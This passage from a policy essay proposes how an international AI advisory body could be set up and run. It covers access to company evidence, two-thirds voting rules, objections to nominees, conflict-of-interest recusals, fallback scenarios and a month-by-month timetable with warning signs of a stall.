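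AI companies seem willing to accept some outside scrutiny. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's models, but only the public ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory third-party testing in the United States for every model above a certain level of computing power, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. If Congress adopted that idea, the advisory body could ask for the testers' reports instead of negotiating with each company.

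Until then, the body would depend on goodwill and publicity. It could publish a list of what it requested and who refused. Companies could ask it to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but not to change its conclusions. Founding governments could add pressure by making cooperation a condition of selling to them. Macron said in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. Small markets acting alone would have little leverage.

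### Decisions, start and review

The panel would adopt a finding if two thirds of its serving members supported it, which means 16 when all 24 seats are full. Nine members could then prevent the panel from endorsing a finding, and under the nationality limit they would have to come from at least five countries. Three regional groups with only their guaranteed seats would have exactly nine members between them, enough to stop the rest from presenting a disputed finding as agreed.

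A finding without enough votes would still appear in the report, with the number of votes and the reasons on each side. The vote would decide only how the report describes the finding, so members would gain much less from blocking it. Readers might find such reports untidy, and companies would quote whichever side suited them. For urgent notices, five members could draft a text and give the others seven days to respond. The notice would go out marked as provisional unless nine members objected.

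*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement that would set binding limits on AI development, combines speed with political control in another way. Its technical body could act quickly, but any member of a small Executive Council could veto the body's decisions. This can work for rules, which governments can withdraw, but it would not work for advice, because nobody can recall a published report and a veto before publication would let any council member suppress it.

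The body would start on a fixed date if at least 18 members had accepted their appointments. Interim rules in the founding text would apply until the members replaced them, so a dispute over procedure could not stop the first meeting. The founders would review the body after two years. Its mandate would end after three years unless a majority of the founders voted to renew it, which would lower the stakes of the first seat formula. If renewal needed consensus, a single government could close the body by objecting. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that its small panel should close after two years without participation, but companies that dislike the panel could then end it by not taking part.

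### Four tests

If one of the two leading AI states refused to take part and told its companies not to cooperate, the body would lose at most two of its 24 members. With 22 left, it would need 15 votes for a finding. Scientists from that country could still apply on their own, and if none did within six months, the selector would fill the seats from a reserve list. If both leading states stayed away, 20 members would remain.

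Losing the evidence would do more damage. The body could fall back on published research and on tests by other countries' institutes of products already on sale. It would assign lower confidence to findings from these sources and list the requests that companies had refused. If it had received almost no unpublished evidence by the two-year review, it would be doing much the same work as the UN panel, and the founders should consider merging the two.

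The selector would circulate the list of nominees 30 days before the vote, and governments could object in writing to a nominee's qualifications or conflicts of interest. The selector could then replace the nominee with a reserve from the same region and field. If the selector refused, a third of the founders (14 if there were 40) could have the name removed from the slate for a separate vote. The other 23 members could start work, and a reserve would hold the disputed seat until the founders decided. Ukraine could have used such a rule against the Russian nominee to the UN panel, though it would have needed support from other governments.

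A bloc of 14 could misuse the rule to challenge every candidate it disliked. The bloc would gain little, because it couldn't choose the replacements and a majority could still restore the original candidate.

Regional groups could recommend candidates, but scientists would also apply directly through an open call. If a group missed the deadline, the selector would choose three applicants from its region to serve for one year, and the group could nominate their successors. Filling seats this way should work better for experts than it did in the South China Sea case, where China did not appoint an arbitrator, because the advisory body needs the scientists' knowledge more than their governments' approval.

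If one region had no suitable applicants, the body could start with 21 members, and if two had none, it could start with 18. If three had none, the body would have only 15 members, too few to start, and the founders would have to ask whether governments wanted it at all.

If a member worked for a developer whose agents had just broken into another company's systems, that member would take no part in the body's finding on the incident. The other two company employees would also step aside, since their employers might benefit from a competitor's embarrassment. The finding would then need 14 votes from the remaining 21 members. All three company employees could answer technical questions in writing, and the body would publish their answers.

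A hidden conflict of interest is harder to deal with. If a member turned out to own undeclared shares, an ethics officer from outside the body would suspend the member. Two members with no company ties would then check every passage the suspended member had worked on and publish any corrections. The body would lose some credibility whatever it did, but unlike the UN panel, it would at least have a known procedure.

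### A timetable and its warning signs

The months below count from the founders' political decision. The advisory body is expected to become operational in month 10, so any stall would be measured from that month.

| Month | Step | Early sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Founders announce the question, the selector and a start date | The announcement contains no date |
| 1–4 | They negotiate and adopt the founding text, with interim rules | Delegations tie the seat formula to an unrelated dispute |
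| 4–6 | Open call and nominations | A regional group asks for a second extension |
| 7 | The selector circulates 24 names and a reserve list | Governments object without giving reasons |
| 8 | Founders vote on the slate | Several governments ask for separate votes |
| 9 | First meeting and election of officers | Members can't agree on an agenda |
| 10 | The reading group begins examining company documents | No company has agreed to terms of access |
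| 12 | First short report | The report contains only published evidence |
| 24 | Review | Founders reopen every part of the text |
| 36 | Mandate ends unless founders renew it | Nobody has scheduled the vote |

The illustrative schedule is ambitious. It allows four months for the founding text and another five before the first meeting, while the UN panel took about 11 months for the first stage and six for the second. Most of the time difference would have to come from having fewer founders and settling the selection method in the first announcement.

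A decision in January 2027 would lead to a first meeting that October. This would fit the timeline Secretary-General António Guterres set out in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, when he called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and *Berliner Zeitung* found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Founders who wait for his successor to take up the idea could lose several months before the first consultation.

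An advisory body can show warning signs even while it keeps to its official schedule. A government may praise the body in public but send only junior diplomats who must refer every question home. Founders may pledge money without transferring it, which leaves the secretariat unable to hire. Well-qualified scientists may decline to apply because they expect political trouble, which would weaken the body even if it started on time.

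A single missed date may only mean a late translation. If the founders miss two steps in a row, they should find out whether the problem is the seats, the access terms or the body itself, and use only the fallback for that problem. They should also agree at the start when to give up. If the body doesn't have 18 members by month 15, the founders could ask the UN panel to take over its question and offer the unspent money to the institutes that test AI systems.
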